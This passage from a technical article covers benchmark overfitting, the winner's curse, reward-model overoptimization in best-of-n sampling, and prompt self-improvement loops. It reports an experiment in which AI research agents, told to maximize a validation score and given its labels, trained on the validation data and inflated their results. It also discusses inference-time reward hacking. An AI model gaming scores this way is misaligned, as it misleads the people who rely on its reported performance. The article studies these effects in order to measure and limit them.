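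The search also used only test scores, not the test labels. When the researchers trained models directly on the test items, accuracy rose to between 98.9 and 100 percent. Choosing settings by test score produced at most a tenth of that gain.

### Similar models make similar errors

One explanation is that the models people submit resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent.

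These averages imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the errors of two models. Under the earlier formula for correlated errors, this correlation reduces the overstatement among equally good candidates by a little more than a third. It also weakens the majority vote, because near-copies of one model have few independent chance gains to combine.

Taking the similarity between models into account improves the formal guarantee only slightly. A standard calculation shows that the 50,000 ImageNet images can measure every one of about 257,000 models to within 1 point, if all the models are fixed in advance. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold. The margin of error grows so slowly with the number of models that this is equivalent to narrowing the margin by only about 4 percent. Mania and colleagues also prove a result for models that depend on earlier scores, but their calculations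 on real data cover only models fixed in advance.

Fregonara and colleagues cite model similarity to explain why the same model so often won on both of their sets. A simpler explanation is that one setting was clearly better than the rest. Similar errors and a clear leader both reduce how much the winner's score is overstated, but a team can't count on either when it compares many different approaches that perform about equally well.

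### Many classes leave less room to overfit

The majority vote in the previous section used yes/no questions, where a random answer is right half the time. With 1,000 classes, a random answer is right only once in a thousand items, so the score of a random list of answers reveals very little about the correct labels.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied how the number of classes affects worst-case overfitting. With k submissions, n items and m classes, a score can be overstated by at most on the order of √(k/(nm)), ignoring logarithmic factors, if k is not too large. Overstating a score by a given amount therefore takes at least roughly m/2 times as many submissions as it would with two classes. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined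 how much overfitting is possible in the worst case.

The protection is weaker when an attacker already has a good model. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit to ImageNet, starting from a model with about 75 percent accuracy. Their most effective approach considered only the labels the model ranked highest for each image. Using only the top two turns each image into a yes/no question again. Even so, their best attack gained only about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions.

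Having many classes explains only some of the evidence. RTE, MRPC and CoLA have two classes each, yet choosing settings by test score overstated accuracy by less than 2 points on average. Kaggle's competition to distinguish dogs from cats also has two classes, and its gap was not unusually large. Having more classes makes it harder to reconstruct the labels from scores, so a multiple-choice exam with four options gets little of this protection. It doesn't reduce the ordinary winner's curse, which depends on the noise in the scores.

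### Successful strategies have short descriptions

Another explanation is that very little information passes from the test set to the final model. Researchers may see thousands of scores, but they usually keep only a short list of familiar choices. Recht and colleagues suggest that the research community may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, because people build on record-setting results and ignore the rest.

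Bertran and colleagues tested this idea with AI research agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier results. The agents, all instances of Claude Opus, worked on eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene data, film reviews, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, language modelling, and a reward model trained on human preferences.

The experiment had three steps:

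1. An *explorer* agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and saw its exact validation score, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer set a new record, a *compressor* agent read its logs and described the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. A *reproducer* agent received only this description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's program, and it trained a new model from the description.

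The explorers produced 41 record-setting models. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers came within 5 percent of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of them, and the count was the same with 64 tokens. The failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model.

The descriptions contained useful information. On the six datasets tested with an empty description, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. In one language-modelling example, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices. A 16-token description was enough to preserve the performance, but with eight tokens it dropped sharply because details such as the batch size no longer fitted.

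On all eight datasets in a second experiment, explorers that received only the one-bit feedback described earlier matched or slightly exceeded the held-out performance of those that received full scores. On the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

#### When the agents did overfit

If a high score comes from peculiarities of the validation set, a reproducer that has never seen that set should not match the score. To check this, the researchers made the agents overfit. They told the explorers that their only goal was to maximize the validation result and let them read the validation examples and labels. For five datasets they also used a smaller validation set. On CIFAR-10, for instance, they cut it from 5,000 images to 200 and added errors to 10 percent of the labels.

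The explorers began to train on the validation data. The researchers counted a model as overfitted if its validation result was more than 10 percent better than its held-out result, and 38 of the 102 record-setting models met that definition. They then gave reproducers a 128-token description of each strategy and counted a reproduction as a failure if the explorer's validation result was more than 5 percent better than the reproducer's.

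| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted (38 models) | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted (64 models) | 6 | 58 |

The check therefore caught all the overfitted models (100 percent sensitivity) and cleared 91 percent of the others (91 percent specificity).

#### How much the experiments explain

These results are good evidence against extreme overfitting in ordinary searches, but the check is too coarse to detect a typical winner's curse. For a model with 94 percent accuracy, a tolerance of 5 percent is 4.7 percentage points, which is more than any of the average overstatements measured by Fregonara and colleagues. The overfitted models were also easy to detect, because their advantage came from training on data that the reproducers didn't have. The experiment didn't test whether the method can identify a model that won by one percentage point through luck.

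A short description also doesn't rule out a small overstatement. It takes only ten bits to specify the best of 1,000 random lists, but in the earlier example that list's score was 1.6 points too high. For 32 tokens, the guarantee is weak. With 100,000 possible tokens, the margin is about 20 points for 5,000 validation items and 6 points for 50,000. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and applies only to the reproducer's model. The small gaps between validation and held-out results are more convincing than the theorem.

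Descriptions can be short because the agents share a lot of knowledge about machine learning, some of it from the benchmarks themselves. Researchers spent years finding out which methods score well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a brief reference to a well-known method can carry information about those test sets. Bertran and colleagues split the standard evaluation data into validation and held-out sets, so their held-out results wouldn't reveal this.

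### Stable rankings and accurate scores

A ranking depends only on the differences between scores, so it stays correct even if every model's score is 2 points too high. Something close to this happened in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment. On RTE, choosing settings on the test set raised the average scores of the eight model types by 1.3 to 2.8 points without changing their order. Across all five benchmarks, only two pairs of neighbouring models swapped places.

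The ranking stays reliable only if everyone tunes in the same way. On MRPC, the language models DeBERTa and RoBERTa averaged 86.2 and 86.0 percent when the researchers tuned both on validation data. Tuning both on the test set raised the averages to 87.2 and 87.1. A team that tuned RoBERTa on the test set but DeBERTa on validation data would have reported 87.1 against 86.2 and wrongly ranked RoBERTa first.

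A ranking can also be stable overall but unreliable at the top. The ImageNet models in Recht and colleagues' study ranged from about 21 to 83 percent accuracy, so most pairs were too far apart to swap places. But on the new test, the leading model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, although both scored 72.2 percent after rounding. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a document search leaderboard, the top public entry had an expected rank of third or fourth on a private set of 45 queries, depending on the measure. With so few queries, chance may explain much of the drop.

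### When the reassurance does not carry over to automated search

The reassuring results come mostly from test sets with thousands of items, and many tests of AI systems are much smaller. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract-puzzle competition, acknowledged a risk of overfitting because about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. Even if all 10,000 entries had been fixed before any were scored, the margin of error needed to cover every score with 95 percent confidence would be 25 percentage points.

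How candidates are generated also matters. Feldman and colleagues argue that well-intentioned researchers are unlikely to accidentally carry out a sophisticated attack on a many-class benchmark. An automated search that keeps whatever raises the score can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Unlike random search, it can combine many small lucky gains, and it can run far more trials than a human team. Automation alone doesn't cause the problem, since Bertran and colleagues' explorers ran up to several hundred rounds without visible overfitting. The same kind of agent overfitted badly once it could read the validation data and was instructed to maximize the score.

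Long candidates deserve more suspicion than short ones. A training strategy that fits into 32 tokens has little room for facts about particular test items, while a program of several thousand lines, or a long prompt revised after each failed task, can contain special rules for many of them. To check a long candidate, a team could ask a fresh agent to rebuild it from a short description. If the rebuilt version scored much lower, that would suggest the original score depended on details of the test, although it could also mean the candidate was too complex to summarize.

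The risk also grows as a search goes on. Once the large improvements have been found, the remaining choices are between candidates that differ by fractions of a point, and overstatement is largest when candidates are nearly tied.

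## Choosing one answer among many by best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling makes a new selection for every question, whereas a search for a good prompt or program usually ends with one winner that a team uses many times. A language model writes n answers to the same question, a proxy scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The proxy is often a *reward model*, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Unit tests and language models acting as judges can also be proxies.

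### Errors that belong to the answer

A model's score on a test set is partly luck, because different questions would have given a different score. By contrast, a reward model that overrates an answer for being long and sounding confident will overrate it every time, usually by exactly the same amount. Scoring the winner again with the same reward model therefore repeats the error.

Adding more questions, even held-out ones, doesn't reduce the upward bias in the winner's score, because the system makes a new selection on each question. Suppose a system picks the best of 16 answers to each question, and the winner's score is on average 1.25 points too high. The average over 100 questions is then about 1.25 points too high, and so is the average over 100,000.

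Finding out how good the winners really are requires a different judge, such as people, a stronger model or more thorough tests. This works only to the extent that the new judge makes different mistakes. If the two judges' errors follow bell curves of equal width and have a correlation of 0.8, the new judge still overrates the winners 80 percent as much as the first judge did.

### When the errors are normal and independent

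An answer's score is U = V + X, where V is its true reward and X is the proxy's error. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, the reliability ratio again gives the share of the winner's advantage that comes from true reward, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022).

The table below applies this to a reward model whose errors have the same standard deviation as the true rewards. One point is one standard deviation of true reward, and a randomly chosen answer gets zero points on average.

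| Answers drawn (n) | Winner's average score | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Half of the apparent gain is error, but the true reward keeps rising as the system draws more answers.

### Rare but very large errors

Now suppose the reward model scores every answer exactly right except for one in 1,000, which gets 20 extra points for an odd phrase that has nothing to do with quality.

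| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that at least one has the phrase | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.9 |

With 100 answers, the system usually picks a very good one. With 3,000, it nearly always picks one containing the phrase, which is often mediocre. This reward model is far more accurate on ordinary answers than the one in the previous table, but it is worse for selecting among thousands.

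Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit when errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The error is independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. When the sum of two such errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is very large.
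- The true reward has a much thinner tail than the error. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, as t grows, the average true reward of answers that score above t approaches the average of all answers. The gain from selection therefore approaches zero, because an extremely high score indicates only a large error in the score.

By contrast, the average true reward of the top-scoring answers grows without bound if the true reward has no upper limit and the error X is light-tailed, meaning that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t grows. Errors that follow a bell curve are light-tailed in this sense.

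Both theorems concern answers that score above a threshold, while best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n answers. The limits still apply as long as scores don't tie, because the winner has the same distribution as an answer drawn from above a random threshold that rises with n.

Exponential errors lie between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, combine them with a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 0.5, the quality of the top-scoring answers levels off at 0.66 while their scores keep rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it a weak form of Goodhart's law when further selection is useless, and a strong form when it does harm. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

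If the errors are independent of quality, best-of-n can't do worse on average than returning a random answer, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. Increasing n too far can lose the earlier gains, but it can't push average quality below that starting point, because a better answer needs a lower error to reach any given score and so is always at least as likely to win.

### How far selection moves the answers

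Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the answers away from what the original model would write. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability with selection to its probability without it, averaged over the answers that selection returns.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from the ranks alone. Let u be the share of the model's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner, u has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers all have to score lower. The logarithm of this ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the winner's average log u is −1/n. Therefore

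KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is exact when no two answers tie, and an upper bound when the model can write the same answer more than once. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a divergence of zero, however many copies the system draws.

The divergence grows slowly. It is 1.8 for 16 answers, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### The rise and fall of true reward

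Gao and colleagues used this measure in the experiment that made the problem widely known. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then selected answers with a proxy and measured their true reward with the large model.

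The true reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the original model's average reward is zero, the curve for best-of-n is

true reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β the damage from selecting too hard. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. If the peak is at 100 answers, the true reward returns to zero only at about 5 million, so it declines gradually when someone draws a few times too many answers. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000.

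Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. An answering model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiment leaves out human error. A real reward model learns from people who sometimes prefer the wrong answer, but in this experiment the large model was right by definition.

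### Why the true reward fell

Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't explain the decline, because such errors would make the true reward rise steadily. Their main explanation is that a reward model learns from ordinary answers, while strong selection picks unusual ones. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and continues to do so for answers that are far too long.

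Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails, another possible cause. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They conclude that the errors probably depend on the true reward. But sampling reveals little about very rare answers. In the example with the odd phrase, a sample of 1,000 answers would not include the phrase more than a third of the time.

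They also give an example in which light-tailed errors still cap the gain. Suppose true rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. It is unbiased at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the extreme scores go to middling answers with large errors, so the winner's true reward approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the middling answers need slightly less luck to reach a high score, which makes it 1.)

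Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the normal case to errors that are correlated with true reward. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. For very high scores, the real share of the score is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With no covariance, this is the ordinary reliability ratio. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove their result for errors that vary less than true rewards, which guarantees a positive share. The share turns negative if the errors are large and much higher for bad answers than for good ones. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, true reward falls by a quarter of a point for each additional point of score.

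Heavy-tailed errors make the dependence more dangerous. In another of their examples, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for worse answers, so the true reward of the top-scoring answers falls towards its lowest possible value.

### Finding the point where more selection does harm

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term *hacking threshold* for the point beyond which further selection raises the proxy's score and the divergence but lowers the true reward. They list four possible patterns for the true reward as n grows: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the last case, it is best not to select at all.

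Their theorem states that the true reward has at most one peak or trough, which would make the threshold easy to find. As worded, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. In the example with the odd phrase, the true reward peaks near n = 100, drops to 0.9 at 3,000, and is back up to 2.5 at 100,000, because the system is then choosing among about a hundred answers that all contain the phrase. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once going up the proxy's ranking.

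Their method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u and looks for the n at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero:

∫ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. With several turning points, this search could stop at the wrong one.

A team can avoid that problem by calculating the whole curve. Suppose it has N answers to a question, sorted from the lowest proxy score to the highest. In a random draw of n answers, the answer in position j wins only if it is drawn and the other n − 1 all come from the j − 1 answers below it. The probability is (j − 1 choose n − 1) / (N choose n). Weighting each answer's true score by this probability and adding the results gives the expected true reward for any n up to N. The team should then check the chosen n on other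 questions, since picking the highest point of a measured curve is another selection.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on small models, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and a separate reward model as the source of true scores. When the true reward rose and then fell, HedgeTune found the peak. HedgeTune also tunes a softer rule that picks an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In a synthetic test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 percent of answers. From about 50 draws onwards, the tuned soft rule had a true reward about 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n.

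### Is best-of-n a good way to choose?

Huang and colleagues earlier found best-of-n suboptimal even with a well-chosen n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it measures success differently. Huang and colleagues used the average true reward, which a few terrible answers can lower sharply. Sriraman and Block use the *win rate*, which is the probability that the selected answer is truly better than a random answer from the original model, with ties counting as half. Under this measure, a terrible answer counts as one loss, just as a slightly worse answer does.

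They measure a reward model's quality by the share of random pairs of answers that it ranks wrongly, here called ε. Best-of-n returns any given answer at most n times as often as the original model does. Comparisons that the reward model gets wrong can therefore be at most n times as common for the winner as for a random answer. By the reward model's own ranking, the winner beats a random answer n/(n + 1) of the time, so

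true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − n × ε

If the reward model misjudges 1 percent of pairs, this guaranteed minimum for the true win rate is highest at n = 9, where it is 81 percent, and falls to zero by n = 100.

Their full result compares best-of-n with any rival method of answering. Best-of-n's shortfall has one part that grows with n, because the reward model makes mistakes, and another that shrinks with n, because a larger sample is more likely to contain the kind of answer the rival would give. With the best n, the total shortfall is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest that any method could guarantee using the same samples and scores.

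This explains why such a simple method is hard to beat, but its results can still be poor. If the reward model misranks 10 percent of pairs, the simple guarantee above is less than 50 percent for every n greater than 1, which is worse than not selecting. Typical errors may do less damage than the worst case.

Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that draws N answers and returns a random one from the top N/M. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the 50 highest-scoring answers. The worst-case damage from the reward model's mistakes depends on M, not N, so drawing more answers no longer increases it. The team still needs some evidence about the reward model's accuracy to choose M.

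### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to detect answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity. Its predictions are accurate only for familiar kinds of answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score.

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of draws and at 512 draws.

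| Selection by | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: 512 | BigBench-Hard: best n | BigBench-Hard: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing answers by familiarity alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. The scores were evidently unreliable on those questions, so they are a weak test of whether the penalty can prevent the decline when the reward model is useful. The figures for the best n are also biased slightly upward, because each is the highest of several measurements.

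Training the network to predict the reward model's own activity mattered. When it was trained to predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws never exceeded 74.9 percent. The method could also reject an excellent answer for being unusual.

### Checkers that pass or fail an answer

Unit tests and many automated judges don't rank answers but accept or reject them. The system draws n answers and submits one of those that pass. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often the submitted answer is correct. Let p be the chance that an answer is correct, τ the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Each draw is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Then

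chance of submitting a correct answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

The second factor is the chance that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it doesn't depend on n.

Suppose 20 percent of answers are correct, and all the correct answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones pass. Out of 100 answers, 20 correct ones and 4 wrong ones pass on average, so 20 of the 24 answers that pass, or 83 percent, are correct.

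| Answers drawn | At least one is correct | Submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83% |

Every submitted answer in the last row has passed the tests, so a team that judged its system by those tests would report 100 percent. Rerunning the tests would not catch the wrong programs, because they would pass again. Raising the ceiling requires better tests. An exact checker, such as a program that verifies formal proofs, has no such ceiling because it never passes a wrong answer.

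The ceiling is much lower for hard questions. If only 1 percent of answers are correct, 17 percent of those the same checker accepts will be correct.

This also makes answers that pass only after many failures less likely to be correct. Suppose half the questions are of the easier kind and half of the harder kind. An answer that passes on the first draw is correct 70 percent of the time, but one that passes on the twenty-first draw, after twenty failures, is correct only 20 percent of the time, because nearly all the questions still without a passing answer by then are of the harder kind.

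Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this pattern in programming tasks. They drew up to 200 programs per task, accepted those that passed the original tests of the HumanEval benchmark, and used a much larger set of tests to check which were correct. False passes became more common as the number of attempts grew. For some weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, so those models could not match the strong model with any number of attempts.

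They also assigned a penalty to each false pass, such as a hidden bug in working software. If the penalty is c times the value of a correct program, submitting is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). When c = 4, that threshold is 80 percent, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. At higher penalties, the best number was sometimes zero.

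### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted answers from weaker models are more often wrong. Iyengar instead measured how often wrong answers pass, and found that this rate rises with the model's strength. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o.

A stronger model's mistakes can be harder to detect even when fewer of its accepted answers are wrong. Suppose a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 30 percent of its wrong answers pass the checker, while a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 2 percent of its wrong answers pass. About 3 percent of the strong model's accepted answers are then wrong, compared with about 15 percent of the weak model's. A team that measured its checker's error rate with an old model should therefore measure it again with the new one.

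Asking several judges helps only if they are fooled by different answers. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions. A third of these answers fooled at least six of the judges. A majority vote makes the more likely verdict even more likely. The majority of nine independent calls accepts a wrong answer 95 percent of the time if each call has a 75 percent chance of accepting it, but only 5 percent of the time if that chance is 25 percent.

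If voting among judges raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers, then with enough draws a smaller share of accepted answers will be correct. On MATH-500, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong answers and from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct ones. The share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Voting over nine calls reduced the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 draws the system answered 4.8 percentage points more questions correctly.

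The best proxy also differs between tasks. Weaver, a score that combines many weak judges and reward models, selected correct answers for 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 questions, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On GPQA, its rate was only about 43 percent, lower than that of a single judge call.

Iyengar therefore recommends testing the options on a small set of questions with known answers before deciding how many answers to draw and how to check them. On new questions, a planner that did this came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule he compared it with lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. One of these rules rejected every software fix that a language-model judge rated below 0.5. When an agent had only one attempt at each problem, this rule lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the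 judge rejected correct fixes that the agent could not replace.

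## Loops that keep any change that scores better

In a self-improvement loop, the winner of one round becomes the starting point for the next, so a change that won by luck stays in the system and affects every later comparison.

### One round of a loop

Hu and Tang studied a simple loop in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. Each round has four steps:

1. The model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four examples that it got wrong.
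2. It writes four new versions of the instruction.
3. The loop scores each version on the selection set and compares it with the current version on the same items.
4. If the best new version scores higher than the current one, it becomes the current version. Otherwise nothing changes.

The loop typically runs for 20 rounds and uses the same selection set throughout. Accepting any change that raises the score is called the *greedy* rule.

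The loops started from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 topics) and GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems). Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The selection sets had 16 to 256 items, and each task had 600 held-out items for measuring true performance.

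### Most rewrites are harmful

In some runs, the researchers also scored every rewrite on the held-out items, without letting the loop use those scores.

| Model and task | First-round rewrites that helped | Later rewrites that helped | Average effect of later rewrites (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 100% | 8% | −13.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 0% | 4% | −10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 0% | 39% | −2.3 |
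| 7B, TREC | 100% | 15% | −7.2 |
| 7B, Banking77 | 25% | 38% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TREC | 100% | 7% | −9.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Banking77 | 100% | 20% | −1.0 |

A crude instruction is often easy to improve once, but most later rewrites make it worse. This hardly changed when a 14B model wrote the instructions for the 1.5B model, as only 9 to 20 percent of the 14B model's later rewrites helped.

Hu and Tang used these runs to check their formula for the winner's curse. They picked each round's best rewrite using a small part of the held-out data, then measured it again on the rest. When they used 16 items to pick the winner, only 1 to 51 percent of its measured advantage over the average rewrite was real, depending on the model and task. For selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the reliability ratio predicted this share with an average error of 6 percentage points. The error fell to 3 points when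 they replaced the bell curve with the actual distribution of effects.

Ordinary loops with small selection sets were a harder test of the formula. Predicting how much an accepted change is overstated also requires an estimate of how good rewrites usually are, which the researchers took from a separate pilot. For changes accepted in the first round, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items (predicted 9.0), 3.2 points with 64 items (predicted 3.8), and 0.1 points with 256 items (predicted 1.3). The formula was much less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 items, the average overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0, although that average covers only four accepted changes.

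### The pre-registered runs

Before the main experiment, Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses. They drew new held-out items and ran each condition eight times. The examples of mistakes now came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurements without giving extra information to the model writing the instructions.

The table shows the results for the greedy rule, in points. Overstatement here refers to the final instruction's score, not its gain.

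| Model and task | Overstatement: 16 items | 64 | 256 | Held-out gain: 16 items | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 |

The overstatement fell from 13–20 points with 16 items to 1–5 points with 256, as the researchers had expected. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058).

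The other four hypotheses had less support. Larger selection sets led to larger real gains on TREC but not on GSM8K. The researchers expected greedy loops with 16 items to hurt performance on Banking77, because this had happened in three exploratory runs, but the average loss was only 0.6 points and could easily have been chance. They also expected two stricter acceptance rules to beat the greedy one, but neither did.

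The overstatement matters most when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang showed this with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. Over eight runs with 16 items, the score on TREC rose by an average of 14.8 points while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5. On Banking77, the score rose by 11.7 points and held-out accuracy by 0.2. With 256 items, the score rose by 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0.

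### How a lucky version could block better ones

A measured gain is the new version's score minus the current version's. If the current version won partly by luck, its score is too high, and a new version has to beat that score on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*.

Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 62.5 percent, so it would get 10 of 16 items right on average, but it got 12 right by luck. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 70 percent now needs at least 13 right to replace it. If its chance errors are independent of the current version's, it gets there 25 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent if the score to beat were 10. The lucky score also keeps out more bad rewrites. One with a true accuracy of 55 percent would beat a score of 10 about 20 percent of the time, but a score of 12 only 3 percent of the time.

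Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the pre-registered runs with 16 items, accepted changes after the first overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 points in a model where every decision uses fresh items. In runs with a 256-item selection set, 61 percent of rewrites scored above the current version in the first round, but only 1.7 percent did after round ten. The share with a positive held-out effect fell less, from 50 to 16 percent.

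However, most of the late rewrites that seemed to help did so by less than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement. The share of rewrites that helped by more than that fell from 32 to 2.3 percent, nearly as steeply as the share that scored higher. The loops may have run out of good rewrites. Lock-in also depends on how much luck a rewrite shares with the version it came from, and a close copy may share most of it.

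Drawing a new selection set every round would remove lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, with three runs. The loops accepted twice as many changes, 39 percent of them harmful, and gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This suggests that an inflated current score may help a loop more than it hurts it. But three runs are too few to be sure, and these loops also had fewer usable rewrites to choose from.

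### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change seems likely to reduce the number of lucky changes that greedy loops accept. Hu and Tang compared the greedy rule with several alternatives.

A *significance test* applies the coin-flip comparison described earlier for REUSE to the items where the two versions differ. At the 5 percent level, the smallest gain that passes is five wins and no losses, a measured gain of 31 points on 16 items.

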